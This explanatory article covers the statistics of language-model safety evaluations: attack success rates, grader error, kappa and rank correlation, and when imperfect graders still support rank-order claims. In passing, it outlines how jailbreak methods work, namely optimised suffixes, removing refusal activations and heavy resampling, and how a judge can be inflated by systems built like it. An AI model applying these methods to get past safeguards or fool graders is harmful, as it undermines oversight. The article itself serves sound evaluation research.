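# When safety evaluations with unreliable graders can still support rank-order conclusions

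## Graders, success rates and agreement statistics

A safety evaluation estimates how often a language model does something its developers meant to prevent, such as giving instructions for making a weapon. Developers and outside researchers use the results to compare models, choose between defenses and decide whether a new attack works better than an old one. A grader, which may be a person or software, decides whether each response counts as harmful. Graders make mistakes and often disagree about the same response.

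### From requests to a ranking

The usual procedure starts with a list of harmful requests, such as the 520 in AdvBench, which many studies reuse. The researcher sends each request to the model either unchanged or modified by an attack, for example one that adds a string of odd characters to make a refusal less likely. An attack that gets the model to comply is a jailbreak. In the notation of *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026), an attack J turns a request q into a prompt p = J(q), the model M answers with a response r = M(p), and the grader E assigns a verdict to the pair (q, r), so the verdict concerns the original request rather than the modified prompt.

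The attack success rate is the number of responses that the grader marked as harmful, divided by the number of requests. Researchers calculate this rate for each system and sort the rates to get a ranking. The systems being compared can be models, attacks, defenses, or combinations of them. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran two attacks on two models with all 520 AdvBench requests, which made four systems and 2,080 responses. One attack, GCG, searches for a string of characters to add to the request. The other removes the pattern of internal activity that produces refusals.

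### Graders and their errors

Graders come in three main kinds. A human annotator reads the response and applies a guideline, which is slow and expensive. A trained classifier is a model tuned on labelled examples to output a category, such as Meta's Llama Guard or the classifier supplied with the HarmBench benchmark. A prompted model, or "LLM judge", is a general-purpose language model given grading instructions, which can range from a single line to a long rubric. Some studies still use a cruder method and search the response for stock refusal phrases. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming (testing a model by attacking it) and found classifiers in 39, LLM judges in 35, phrase matching in 14 and human annotation in 13, with many papers using more than one.

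Graders can misjudge even easy cases. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) describes a model that was asked for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent and instead replied with a warning to keep detergent away from children. The phrase matcher counted this as a successful attack because the reply contained no stock refusal phrase. In another case, the model was asked how to mine cryptocurrency on hijacked devices and instead explained how to investigate a compromised wallet. An LLM judge counted that as a success too.

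Calling these verdicts errors presupposes a standard. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define it as an "oracle" criterion, a precise statement of which responses count as harmful. The true rate is the share of requests whose responses would count as harmful if someone applied that criterion without error. A grader's true positive rate is the chance that it flags a response that is harmful, and its false positive rate is the chance that it flags one that is not. The attack success rate to expect from an imperfect grader is then

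expected attack success rate = true positive rate × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose 5% of a system's responses are harmful, and the grader catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 3% of the rest. The expected attack success rate is 0.90 × 5% + 0.03 × 95%, or about 7.4%. Nearly two fifths of the flags are false, although the grader is right about 97% of the harmless responses. When harm is rare, even a small false positive rate can produce a large share of the flags, because it applies to almost all the responses.

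Nobody observes the true rate directly, so researchers use imperfect human labels in its place. In the study by Wan and colleagues, one author labelled the responses alone and could not verify some of the claims in them, for instance about the history of unfamiliar countries. The team treats the labels as one explicit reference, not as ground truth. True and false positive rates from such a study are relative to the labeller.

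### Agreement between graders

The simplest way to compare two graders is to count how often they give the same verdict. This raw agreement can mislead, since two graders who each flag very little will agree on most responses without looking at them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if two graders each flagged at their own overall rate, independently of each other. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for below-chance agreement.

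OpenAI Moderation, a classifier for filtering content, makes a useful example. Wan and colleagues compared it with their human labels on the 1,040 responses from the GCG attack. Their counts of misses and false alarms give this table:

| | Human: harmful | Human: not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: harmful | 13 | 45 | 58 |
| Classifier: not harmful | 35 | 947 | 982 |
| Total | 48 | 992 | 1,040 |

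The classifier and the human agree on 13 + 947 = 960 responses, or 92.3%. The classifier flags 5.6% of all responses and the human flags 4.6%. If the flags were independent, both would flag the same response 0.3% of the time and both would pass it 90.1% of the time, so chance agreement is 90.3%. Kappa is (0.923 − 0.903) / (1 − 0.903) = 0.21.

The same 92.3% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.85 if about half the responses were harmful, because chance agreement would then be close to 50%. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) shows this effect of balance with two veterinary examiners who judged the left eyes of 60 dogs. The examiners agreed on 53 dogs, passing 52 and failing one, and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the agreed cases into 27 passes and 26 failures and left the seven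 disagreements unchanged, kappa rose to 0.77.

Safety evaluations often produce unbalanced verdicts because well-defended models refuse nearly everything. High agreement can also occur with low kappa when a model fails nearly everything. In *AdversaBench*, Khandelwal (2026) had three language models judge the answers of a deliberately weak model that failed almost every test. Pairs of judges agreed on 80 to 87% of verdicts, but their kappas were between −0.05 and −0.11.

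A low kappa on unbalanced data can be an artefact of the imbalance, but it can also reflect real grader errors. OpenAI Moderation missed 35 of the 48 responses that the annotator called harmful, which is a serious failure. On the same responses, an LLM judge with written criteria reached a kappa of 0.81 against the same labels. Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting agreement for each label separately, which helps to distinguish the two situations. Agreement on a label is twice the number of cases where both graders chose it, divided by the sum of the times each grader chose it. In the table above, that gives 96% for "not harmful" and 25% for "harmful".

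Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement beyond chance, but handles more than two graders, missing verdicts and any type of scale. Rare labels lower it in the same way. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six language models decide, among other things, whether a chatbot had refused a request. The judges agreed 99.2% of the time on Telugu versions of requests for advice and automated decisions in fields such as finance, where refusals were very rare, but alpha was 0.05. They agreed 95.5% of the time on English requests about violence and crime, and alpha was 0.90.

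*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* notes that alpha and kappa also do not distinguish systematic bias from random error. This limitation matters more for comparisons than the previous one. A grader who is harsher than a colleague on every system and a grader who errs at random can have similar values.

Both statistics describe verdicts on single responses, whereas rank correlation describes how similarly two graders order the systems. Spearman's coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two lists after each value is replaced by its rank. Kendall's tau is the share of system pairs that two graders put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Both coefficients range from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. They can be high when kappa is low, because graders can disagree on single responses and still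 rank the systems similarly.

### How far the rates move with the grader

*ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft tool that builds an evaluation from a written specification. Because the specification records each choice, the researchers could change one and hold the rest fixed. In their main case, on conversational deception, a language model played the user in six-turn conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 across 120 scenarios, and a judge scored each transcript on ten criteria. The reported rate is the share of transcripts that comply with the policy, so higher is better, unlike with an attack success rate.

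When GPT-5.5 was also the judge, the rate was 82%. Judging the same transcripts five more times gave 81 to 83%, and three reruns with new conversations gave 82 to 87%. Changing the judge had a larger effect, with Anthropic's Opus-4.7 giving 80% and xAI's Grok-4.3 giving 95% on the original transcripts. The rate also depended on how strict the evidence requirement was. With GPT-5.5 still judging, it rose from about 80% when any plausible evidence was enough to above 90% when the judge needed unambiguous evidence.

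The GPT-5.5 and Opus-4.7 judges flagged transcripts at similar rates but disagreed on 26 of the 120. Both judges flagged only 10 of the 36 transcripts that at least one of them flagged, and the kappa between them is about 0.30.

Fogliato and colleagues then produced 120 transcripts for each of three models and had all three judges score every transcript. The compliance rates, in percent, were:

| Judge | GPT-5.5 under test | Opus-4.7 under test | Grok-4.3 under test |
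|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82 | 64 | 50 |
| Opus-4.7 | 80 | 97 | 67 |
| Grok-4.3 | 95 | 99 | 97 |

No two judges rank the models in the same order. The GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.3 judges rank two of the three pairs of models in opposite orders, which gives a Kendall's tau of −0.33. The Grok-4.3 judge's order is weak evidence, though, since only four points separate its first model from its last. The judges disagree much more about Opus-4.7. The GPT-5.5 judge flagged 43 of that model's transcripts, and the Opus-4.7 judge flagged 4.

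To check whether deception was an unusual case, the team ran a similar analysis for three other concepts: how models represent disability, how they respond to people in crisis, and whether they infer sensitive attributes. For each concept, rerunning a fixed specification changed the rate by only a few points. Replacing the judge most consistently produced larger changes, though not always the largest. For crisis response, the way the scenarios drew out the behaviour mattered most, and the rate differed by more than 30 points between the worst-case mode and a naturalistic mixture. For sensitive attributes, nothing the team varied changed the overall rate by more than about 6 points. The size of the judge's effect in one evaluation is therefore a poor predictor of its size in another. The team picked its judges by hand, so the ranges do not estimate how much graders in general would differ.

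A judge is a model plus a set of instructions, and either could cause such differences. Mu compared six graders from the jailbreak literature, running five of them on the same model with their own published prompts and procedures. The sixth, HarmBench, kept its own classifier. On 400 responses with human labels, the best grader was JADES, which splits a request into sub-questions and scores the response on each. It agreed with the labels 92.3% of the time and had a false positive rate of 5.8%. HarmBench agreed 88.3% of the time.

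A second set of 330 responses excluded explicit refusals, leaving harder cases. Human annotators had labelled 73 of them as successful attacks. JADES reached 95.2% agreement with the human labels, against 85.5% for the JailbreakBench grader, which gives a single overall verdict. Each dataset came from a team that had also built one of the six graders, which calls for some caution, but JADES had the highest agreement on both.

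Mu reports each grader's error rates but not its attack success rate. For the second dataset, the success rates follow from the published figures. The JailbreakBench grader must have flagged about 85 responses, around 30 of them wrongly, and missed about 18 real successes. Its attack success rate would be roughly 26%, against 23% for JADES and 22% for the human labels. The success rates differ less than the individual verdicts do because misses and false alarms partly cancel. The similar rates are due to luck as much as accuracy, and the errors could cancel less on another set of responses.

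Davis and colleagues kept the grading prompt fixed and changed the grader model. The measured attack success rate of one jailbreak method, I-GCG, ranged from 6% to 88% depending on the grader. The widest gap between judges in the Microsoft study was smaller. On the same 120 conversations with Opus-4.7, one judge put compliance at 64% and another at 99%. Differences this large leave open what we can conclude about rank order.

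## Decide what is being claimed: an order, a gap or a level

A rank-order claim is that one system scores higher than another, without specifying by how much. A cardinal claim is about size, such as the gap between two rates, their ratio, or the level of one of them. Grader errors that invalidate one of these claims can leave another valid. A developer choosing between two models may need only the order, but one deciding whether a model is safe enough to release needs a level, which judges that disagree as much as those in the Microsoft study could not provide.

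### Which errors each claim allows

Rearranging the formula for the expected attack success rate gives

expected attack success rate = false positive rate + (true positive rate − false positive rate) × true rate

If a grader has the same error rates on every system, the share of responses it is expected to flag rises or falls in a straight line with the share that are actually harmful. The line slopes upward as long as the grader is more likely to flag a harmful response than a harmless one.

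Suppose that 20% of system A's responses and 10% of system B's are truly harmful, and that a developer has set a limit of 15%. One grader misses 40% of the harmful responses but never raises a false alarm. Another catches every harmful response but also flags 10% of the harmless ones. Leaving sampling error aside, they would report:

| | A | B | Gap | Ratio | Below 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
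| True rates | 20% | 10% | 10 points | 2.0 | B only |
| Grader with misses | 12% | 6% | 6 points | 2.0 | both |
| Grader with false alarms | 28% | 19% | 9 points | 1.5 | neither |

Both graders put A above B. Any grader with an upward slope will do the same on average, but with a flatter slope the researcher needs more requests to tell the systems apart.

The observed gap in points equals the true gap multiplied by the difference between the grader's true and false positive rates. That difference is 0.6 for the grader with misses and 0.9 for the grader with false alarms, so a true gap of 10 points shows up as 6 points with the first and 9 with the second. Unless the grader is perfect, the observed gap understates the true one. An observed gap of ten points would mean that A is higher by exactly ten points only if the grader added the same number of points to both rates, which constant error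 rates do not do.

"Twice as high" can remain correct when a grader misses harm, even though it sounds like a stronger claim than "ten points higher", which cannot. Misses scale both rates by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. False alarms distort the ratio, and the distortion grows as harm becomes rarer. With true rates of 2% and 1%, the grader with false alarms would report 11.8% and 10.9%, so a system that is harmful twice as often would look only 8% worse.

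A threshold claim has the opposite weakness, because misses can let a system pass when its true rate exceeds the limit. This happens to A when the grader with misses scores it at 12%. A grader that catches every harmful response can only overstate the rate, so a result below the limit is good evidence that the true rate is too. False alarms can still make a limit impossible to meet, since a model that never produced a harmful response would score 10% with the other grader.

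All this assumes equal error rates on both systems; if they differ, even the order can be wrong.

Real evaluations show the same contrast between orders and levels. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tests 12 versions of a grading prompt on the same responses from six models. The average Kendall's tau between two prompts' rankings was 0.89, so two rankings differed on fewer than one of the 15 model pairs on average. DeepSeek ranked least safe and MiniMax safest under every prompt. On the 100 requests about copyright, however, the harmful rate varied by 39.6 points depending on the prompt. The results support the claim that DeepSeek is less safe than MiniMax, but not any particular rate for copyright violations.

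A complete ranking is a much larger claim than a single comparison because it covers every pair of models, and 13 models make 78 pairs. In the six-model experiment, the reversals were mostly among the four models in the middle. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 13 models. The six most stable models, including those ranked highest and lowest, had rank standard deviations of at most 0.78 across evaluation conditions, compared with 1.30 to 2.57 for the seven models with average ranks between 5.9 and 10.5. Someone choosing between two middle-ranked models would learn little from the stability of the top and bottom ranks.

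### Rates that measure different things

Even a rank-order claim requires two rates that estimate the same kind of quantity. Chouldechova and colleagues call this condition conceptual coherence and illustrate it with a medical trial. If researchers compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, a higher figure for the new drug would not show that it works better.

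Their main example is a published comparison of two jailbreaks on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. Huang and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 0.89 for their own method, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for GCG, with the same classifier grading both. Generation Exploitation varies the settings that control how the model samples its words. The team drew eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model then picked the most promising one, and the classifier judged it. For GCG, the team spent 500 steps optimising the string of characters added to the request and then generated a single response.

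The 0.89 therefore estimates, roughly, how often at least one of 392 attempts succeeds, while the 0.31 estimates how often a single attempt succeeds. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%. Even a perfect grader would not make the two figures comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that would also give GCG 392 attempts, using the strings from its intermediate steps.

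Repeated sampling can rival a jailbreak. The same team sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, at a setting that makes the output very random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study by Chu and colleagues reported 31% for the same requests with one response each. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in that study reached 88% on this model with about 50 attempts, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different graders, so the comparison is approximate, but a new jailbreak tested with many attempts should at least beat plain requests given the same number.

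The counting rule can also reverse an order. Suppose model A always complies with 30% of requests and never with the rest, while each response from model B has a 5% chance of complying, whatever the request. With one response per request, A's rate is 30% and B's is 5%. With 50 responses per request, counting a request if any response complies, A stays at 30% and B rises to 92%. Both orders are correct, since A is the greater risk if people ask once and B if an attacker keeps trying.

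Attack success rates also differ in ways that the name doesn't show. Researchers test an attack either on the requests they used to tune it or on new ones. They either use one template for every request or build a new attack for each. Chouldechova and colleagues found that even the label "Top-1" refers to different calculations in different papers.

Comparisons between categories of harm have a similar problem. A model may fail more often on adult content than on hate speech only because the test's hate speech requests were easier. The comparison would make sense if the requests in each category were a sample of what users actually send.

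### Comparing two differences

Some claims sound like rank-order claims but depend on size. "This defense helps model A more than model B" is one of them, because it compares two differences:

| | Without defense | With defense | Reduction in points | Reduction in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 40% | 20 | 33% |
| Model B | 15% | 5% | 10 | 67% |

The defense helps A more in points but B more in relative terms. The reduction is also larger for B in log-odds, the scale of the usual statistical model for rates (1.21 against 0.81). The four rates keep the same order on all of these scales, and only the comparison of the two reductions changes.

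Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one factor depends on another, as the effect of the defense here depends on the model. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, used a hypothetical memory experiment to explain why many interactions have no fixed direction. People recall items after 5 or 20 seconds, under two conditions. Recall is better in one condition at both delays. It falls over time in both conditions, but further in the worse one. The natural conclusion is that people forget faster in that condition.

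Loftus drew four possible curves linking the quality of the stored information to the chance of a correct answer. On every curve, better information gives a higher chance. Two of the curves support the natural conclusion that people forget faster in the condition where recall fell further. On the third, they forget at the same rate in both conditions, and on the fourth, they forget more slowly in the condition where recall fell further. All four curves support the claims that one condition gives better memory and that memory declines with time.

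Whether this matters for a defense depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If the claim is about percentage points of harmful responses, and the grader has the same error rates throughout, both measured reductions shrink by the same factor and the larger one stays larger. But evaluators often use the rate as a proxy for something else, such as how hard the model is to break. Going from 15% to 5% might take a bigger improvement in robustness than going from 60% to 40%, and evaluators can't tell from the rates alone.

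Some interactions hold on any scale that preserves order, because the defense either moves the two models' rates in opposite directions or reverses the models' order. If the defense lowers A's rate from 60% to 40% but raises B's from 15% to 25%, no such rescaling can turn B's increase into a decrease. If it lowers A's rate from 60% to 10% and B's from 40% to 30%, A starts above B and ends below it, so A's reduction is larger on every such scale.

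*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) adds a borderline category for cases where one effect appears to be zero. An example would be a model that refuses everything with and without the defense. Any reduction for another model is larger than no reduction, whatever the scale. But a model near 0% leaves little room to observe an improvement, so failing to detect one does not show that the defense had no effect.

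Researchers often overlook the problem. Wagenmakers and colleagues classified 66 interactions from a year of the journal *Psychology and Aging* and found only four that clearly crossed. They also showed 100 people, mostly psychology students and academics, an interaction that depended on the scale, and four of them recognised this dependence.

### Averages of graded scores

Many graders give a severity score instead of a yes or no. Averaging scores from 0 to 5 treats each step up the scale as the same increase in harm. Suppose every response from system A scores 2, while system B scores 0 in 70% of cases and 5 in the other 30%. A has the higher average, 2.0 against 1.5, and looks more harmful. If the top grade counts as 10 instead of 5, B has the higher average, 3.0 against 2.0, even though every response keeps the same grade.

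The share of responses at or above each grade shows why this happens:

| | 1 or above | 2 or above | 3 or above | 4 or above | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

To get the difference between two averages, multiply the difference between the two shares in each column by the size of the step up to that grade, then add the results. With equal steps, the sum is 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.5 in A's direction. Making the top grade worth 10 increases the last step from 1 to 6, and the sum becomes −1.0.

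If one system has at least as large a share as the other in every column, and a larger share in at least one, no choice of step sizes can reverse the order of their averages. This condition is called first-order stochastic dominance. When it fails, as it does here, each system has the higher average under some choice of step sizes. The evaluator then has to decide how much worse a severe response is than a mild one, or report a particular column, such as the share at 4 or above. Comparing medians avoids choosing step sizes, but A's median of 2 and B's of 0 would hide the 30% of responses with the worst possible score.

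OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) contains both kinds of summary. Human reviewers rated the safety of responses from 0 to 3, and the company's o3 model averaged 2.46, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.44 to 2.48. The interval reflects sampling error, not doubt about whether "borderline safe" deserves exactly twice the score of "borderline unsafe". A separate analysis shows that the new training method moved responses from more severe to less severe categories of harm. The main text gives each severity category as a share of unsafe responses, while an appendix gives it as a share of all responses. The appendix version is the right one for checking dominance, because a system with very few unsafe responses could still have a large severe share among them.

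Dominance can also serve as a training target. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026), a model assigns each response a safety cost, and the RAD method is designed to improve the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. Most of the RAD models had lower costs than the baselines under weightings that emphasised different parts of the distribution. This is weaker evidence than dominance, which requires an advantage at every cut.

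Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that even dominance in the grades is not enough to rank the averages of what the grades measure, because each grade covers a range and two groups can differ within it. In one of their examples, 20% of group A are "not too happy", 60% "pretty happy" and 20% "very happy". For group B the shares are 19%, 53% and 28%, so B dominates. Bond and Lang then fit a normal distribution of underlying happiness to each group. B has the higher mean but a larger spread, so the unhappiest people in B are unhappier than those in A. A scale that stretches the low end far enough gives A the higher average. Two normal curves with different spreads always cross, so Bond and Lang conclude that such surveys can almost never rank average happiness without further assumptions.

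Critics accept the mathematics but doubt that the necessary distortions are realistic. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, measure the unevenness of a scale's steps with an index from 0, for equal steps, to 1, for a single jump. Four methods of estimating how people in Britain use an 11-point scale gave values between 0.105 and 0.151. They reproduced 28,513 estimates from 72 economics papers on wellbeing. About 60% of the estimates could change sign under some choice of steps, but only 18% could do so with an index below 0.15. Almost none of the papers' main results that were significant at the 5% level could change sign within that limit.

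Kaiser and Lepinteur also tested the objection about ranges by asking people where they stood within their chosen category. The finer answers gave nearly the same estimates. Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Happy Times*, used the time people took to answer as evidence about the underlying distribution. They rejected the usual assumptions in some cases but found that the conventional models broadly held up.

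These replies are only partly reassuring for harm scores. Doubling the value of the top grade in the example above gives 0.50 on Kaiser and Lepinteur's index, which they would consider implausible for a survey. But a much smaller change erases A's lead. If the two lowest steps are worth 0.75 each and the other three about 1.17 each, the averages are equal, and the index is only 0.10. Ratios are even more sensitive to step sizes. In the wellbeing data, the estimated effect of unemployment relative to income could vary tenfold under plausible steps, so a claim of "twice the average severity" needs much stronger support than "more severe on average".

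The steps on a harm rubric may also be far less even than those on a satisfaction scale. The top grade can include both a rough outline of a weapon and complete instructions for making it, and the difference between those two may matter more than all the lower steps together. Evaluators have to choose how much weight to give each level of harm, preferably before seeing which system the weights favour, because they cannot derive the weights from survey evidence about how people space their answers.

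## Why graders can disagree on cases and agree on the order

Two graders can disagree on many individual responses and still rank the systems the same way, for two reasons. A grader with a lower threshold for harm gives every system a higher rate of harmful responses, and random misses and false alarms average out over many responses.

### A difference in strictness

Suppose one grader flags only clear instructions for causing harm, and another also flags vague or partial ones. The first flags 10% of system A's responses and 20% of system B's. The second flags all of those and others, totaling 40% of A's and 60% of B's. With 100 responses per system, both graders flag 30 responses, only the second flags another 70, and neither flags the remaining 100. They agree on 65% of the verdicts. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.30. Both graders still rank the systems in the same order, because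 each flags more of B's responses than A's.

The second grader does not need to add the same amount to both systems. In percentage points,

second grader's gap = first grader's gap + (extra flags on B − extra flags on A)

where the gap is B's rate minus A's, and the extra flags on a system are those that only the second grader raised minus those that only the first one raised. In the example, the second grader's gap is 10 + (40 − 30) = 20 points. The order reverses only if the second grader adds more to A than to B, and the difference exceeds the first grader's gap. This uneven part of a grader's harshness is the grader-by-system interaction.

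### Random errors

Suppose two graders both apply the right criterion but each gets 30% of verdicts wrong, at random and independently of the other. If 30% of A's responses are truly harmful, each grader flags 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 70% = 42% of all A's responses. The graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. They would agree 51% of the time by chance, so kappa is only 0.14.

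If half of B's responses are truly harmful, each grader flags 50% of them. The true gap of 20 points has shrunk to 8, but it still has the right sign. Whether one grader gets the order right then depends on the number of requests. With 400 per system, the standard error of the gap, which is the typical size of its sampling error, is

√(0.42 × 0.58 / 400 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 400) = 3.5 points

The expected gap is about 2.3 standard errors, so either grader alone puts B above A about 99% of the time. With 50 requests per system, the standard error is almost 10 points, and either grader gets the order right only about 75% of the time. A grader who made no errors would need about 60 requests per system to reach 99%.

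Adding requests helps only if the errors are independent across responses and equally common on both systems. A grader who misunderstands a category of requests will repeat the mistake throughout that category, so adding more requests of the same kind will not help.

### High agreement and opposite orders

In the third example, one grader flags 10% of A's responses and 11% of B's. The other gives the same verdicts but also flags another 3% of A's responses. With 1,000 responses per system, the graders disagree on 30 of 2,000 verdicts, and kappa is about 0.92. But the first grader gives B the higher flag rate by one point, and the second gives A the higher rate by two. Collecting more responses would make each grader's order more certain, but the two orders would still conflict.

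A high kappa is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for agreement on the order. Kappa pools all the disagreements, whereas the order depends on how they are divided between the systems and how far apart the systems' scores are.

The gaps that two graders find between two systems can differ by at most the sum of the graders' disagreement rates on those systems. If they disagree on 2% of each system's responses and one finds a gap of more than 4 points, the other will rank the systems in the same order. In the third example, the graders disagreed on 3% of A's responses and none of B's, which was enough to reverse a one-point gap.

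### The precedent from search engines

Researchers who evaluate search engines faced this problem decades ago. They use test collections, which consist of documents, search topics, and assessors' judgments of which documents are relevant to each topic. A search system scores well if it places the relevant documents near the top of its results. Assessors often disagree about relevance, so researchers asked whether using a different assessor would change the ranking of systems.

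Voorhees (1998) investigated this in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, using collections from TREC, a series of search evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. One assessor had already judged the documents for each topic, and two more judged a sample of them again. For one collection, the sample contained up to 200 relevant and 200 non-relevant documents per topic. Choosing one of the three assessors for each of m topics gives 3^m equally plausible sets of verdicts, and researchers can rank the systems under many of them.

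Voorhees (2000), in a journal article with the same title, reported very high correlations between the rankings despite substantial differences in the verdicts. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, put the overlap between assessors in that work at 0.36 and Kendall's tau between the rankings at 0.890. Overlap is the number of documents the assessors agree are relevant, divided by the number any of them considers relevant. A tau of 0.890 means about 5.5% of system pairs changed order. Search researchers often treat two rankings as equivalent when tau is 0.9 or more.

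Parry and colleagues repeated the experiment on a TREC collection from 2019, which has shorter documents, four grades of relevance and no written descriptions of what the searcher wanted. Eight researchers, two per topic, judged the documents again. The overlap was only 0.15, but tau was 0.897.

Part of the reason for this stability may be that systems in a search evaluation share documents. An assessor judges each document once, and that verdict counts for every system that retrieves it, so a lenient assessor tends to help all the systems on that topic. The search findings are encouraging for safety evaluators, but safety evaluation is a harder case because each model writes its own responses, and a grader can favor or penalize one model for its style.

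Even in search, particular systems can move a lot while the overall ranking stays stable. Parry and colleagues found that closed-source language models, and systems trained to imitate them, often ranked lower under the new verdicts. They suggest that years of development against the same collection may have fitted some systems to the original assessors' preferences. They also scored their human annotators as if the annotators were search systems, and estimated a practical ceiling of about 0.81 on the collection's main measure. The leading systems already score between 0.78 and 0.80, so the collection can no longer distinguish them from human judges.

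### When language models became the assessors

Language models have since taken over some of the assessors' work. In *Judging the Judges* (2025), Rahmani, Siro and colleagues compared 42 sets of relevance labels that eight teams produced with language models. The labels covered 4,423 pairs of queries and passages on a four-point scale. Kappa between the model and human labels ranged from 0.06 to 0.29, but tau between the rankings of search systems based on model labels and the ranking based on human labels ranged from 0.83 to 0.95.

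Kappa was also a poor guide to which set of labels would rank the systems best. The set with the highest kappa, 0.29, had a tau of 0.90. Labels from a simple GPT-3.5 prompt had a kappa of 0.08 and a slightly higher tau of 0.92. The highest tau, 0.95, came from a set with a kappa of 0.18. Three other sets had a kappa of zero on whether a passage deserved the top grade, as would a grader that never awards that grade, yet their tau was 0.94. A judge can evidently use only part of the scale without much harm to the ranking.

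The main doubts concern systems that share something with the judge. If the same language model ranks the documents and then assesses their relevance, the evaluation becomes circular. In an experiment described by Rahmani and colleagues, Clarke and Dietz built a search run with the method that had produced the automatic verdicts for a 2024 TREC evaluation. The run consistently scored better under the automatic verdicts than under manual ones. In other experiments, language models were more likely to call a document relevant if it contained the query, even when the rest of the text was random words. A high correlation across ordinary systems is weak evidence about a system that exploits such a flaw, because the judge inflates only that system's score.

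Safety evaluators face the same risk whenever an attack or a model affects the grader as well as the outcome.

### Recent benchmarks with several judges

Four benchmarks from 2026 let us compare case-level and system-level agreement between language-model judges. They measure response quality, not resistance to attack, but the statistics work the same way.

*WHBench* (Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar, 2026) had 22 models answer 47 questions about women's health three times each. Two judges scored the answers on 23 criteria, and the total determined whether an answer was labelled correct, partially correct or incorrect. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice needs that a user implies but does not state. To check the main judge, three judges marked seven models' responses in 50 conversations as pass, partial or fail.

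*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) asked models for military planning briefs, and three judges checked 216 briefs from ten models against lists of pass-or-fail requirements. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 178 requests that users had sent to a scientific assistant. Three judges scored each of the 1,602 results from 0 to 10 and decided whether it was fully successful.

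| | Models | Judges | Kappa | Spearman | Best minus worst model, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHBench, Maurya and colleagues | 22 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.92 | 37 |
| ProactBench, Harfi and colleagues | 7 | 3 | 0.35 to 0.46 | 0.64 to 0.89 | 20 |
| MA-Bench, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues | 10 | 3 | 0.61 to 0.70 | 0.89 to 0.94 | 23 |
| K-Bench, Brueckner and colleagues | 9 | 3 | about 0.50 | about 0.93 on average | at least 42 |

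The two K-Bench coefficients follow from other published figures. The judges split on 35% of the success verdicts, which gives a multi-grader kappa of about 0.50. Brueckner and colleagues report the agreement between rankings as Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the judges produce the same ranking and averages 0.33 for three judges with unrelated rankings. Their W of 0.955 corresponds to an average Spearman coefficient of about 0.93 between pairs of judges.

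WHBench has the lowest kappa in the table and one of the highest rank correlations. Part of the low kappa comes from the cut-offs between labels. An answer needs a score of 80% to count as correct, so two judges who give it 79% and 81% disagree on the label. Kappa was 0.54 on the eight categories of criteria behind the scores. The rank correlation is high in large part because the models' average scores are far apart, ranging from 35.2% to 72.1%.

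Even so, a Spearman coefficient of 0.916 among 22 models means that the two judges' ranks for a typical model differ by two to three places. A difference of that size could easily reorder the models in second to fifth place, which are only 3.5 points apart, but it is too small to confuse the best models with the worst.

ProactBench has fewer models with closer scores, and its rank correlations are much less certain. The lowest correlation, 0.64, has a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.96. The GPT-5.4 judge ranked GPT-5.5 first overall, while the other two judges, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi-K2.6, ranked Qwen3.5-397B first.

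Kappa did not indicate where the judges' rankings would differ. On needs that the user implied early in the conversation, the GPT-5.4 and Claude judges had a kappa of 0.43 but a rank correlation of only 0.14. On responses after the user had finished the task, kappa was lower, at 0.37, but the rank correlation was 0.96. With seven models, these correlations are too imprecise to establish a general pattern. But all three judges ranked GPT-5.5 first at adding something useful after the task was complete, although its lead over the second model was 25.5 points with the GPT-5.4 judge, 8.2 with Claude and 5.0 with Kimi.

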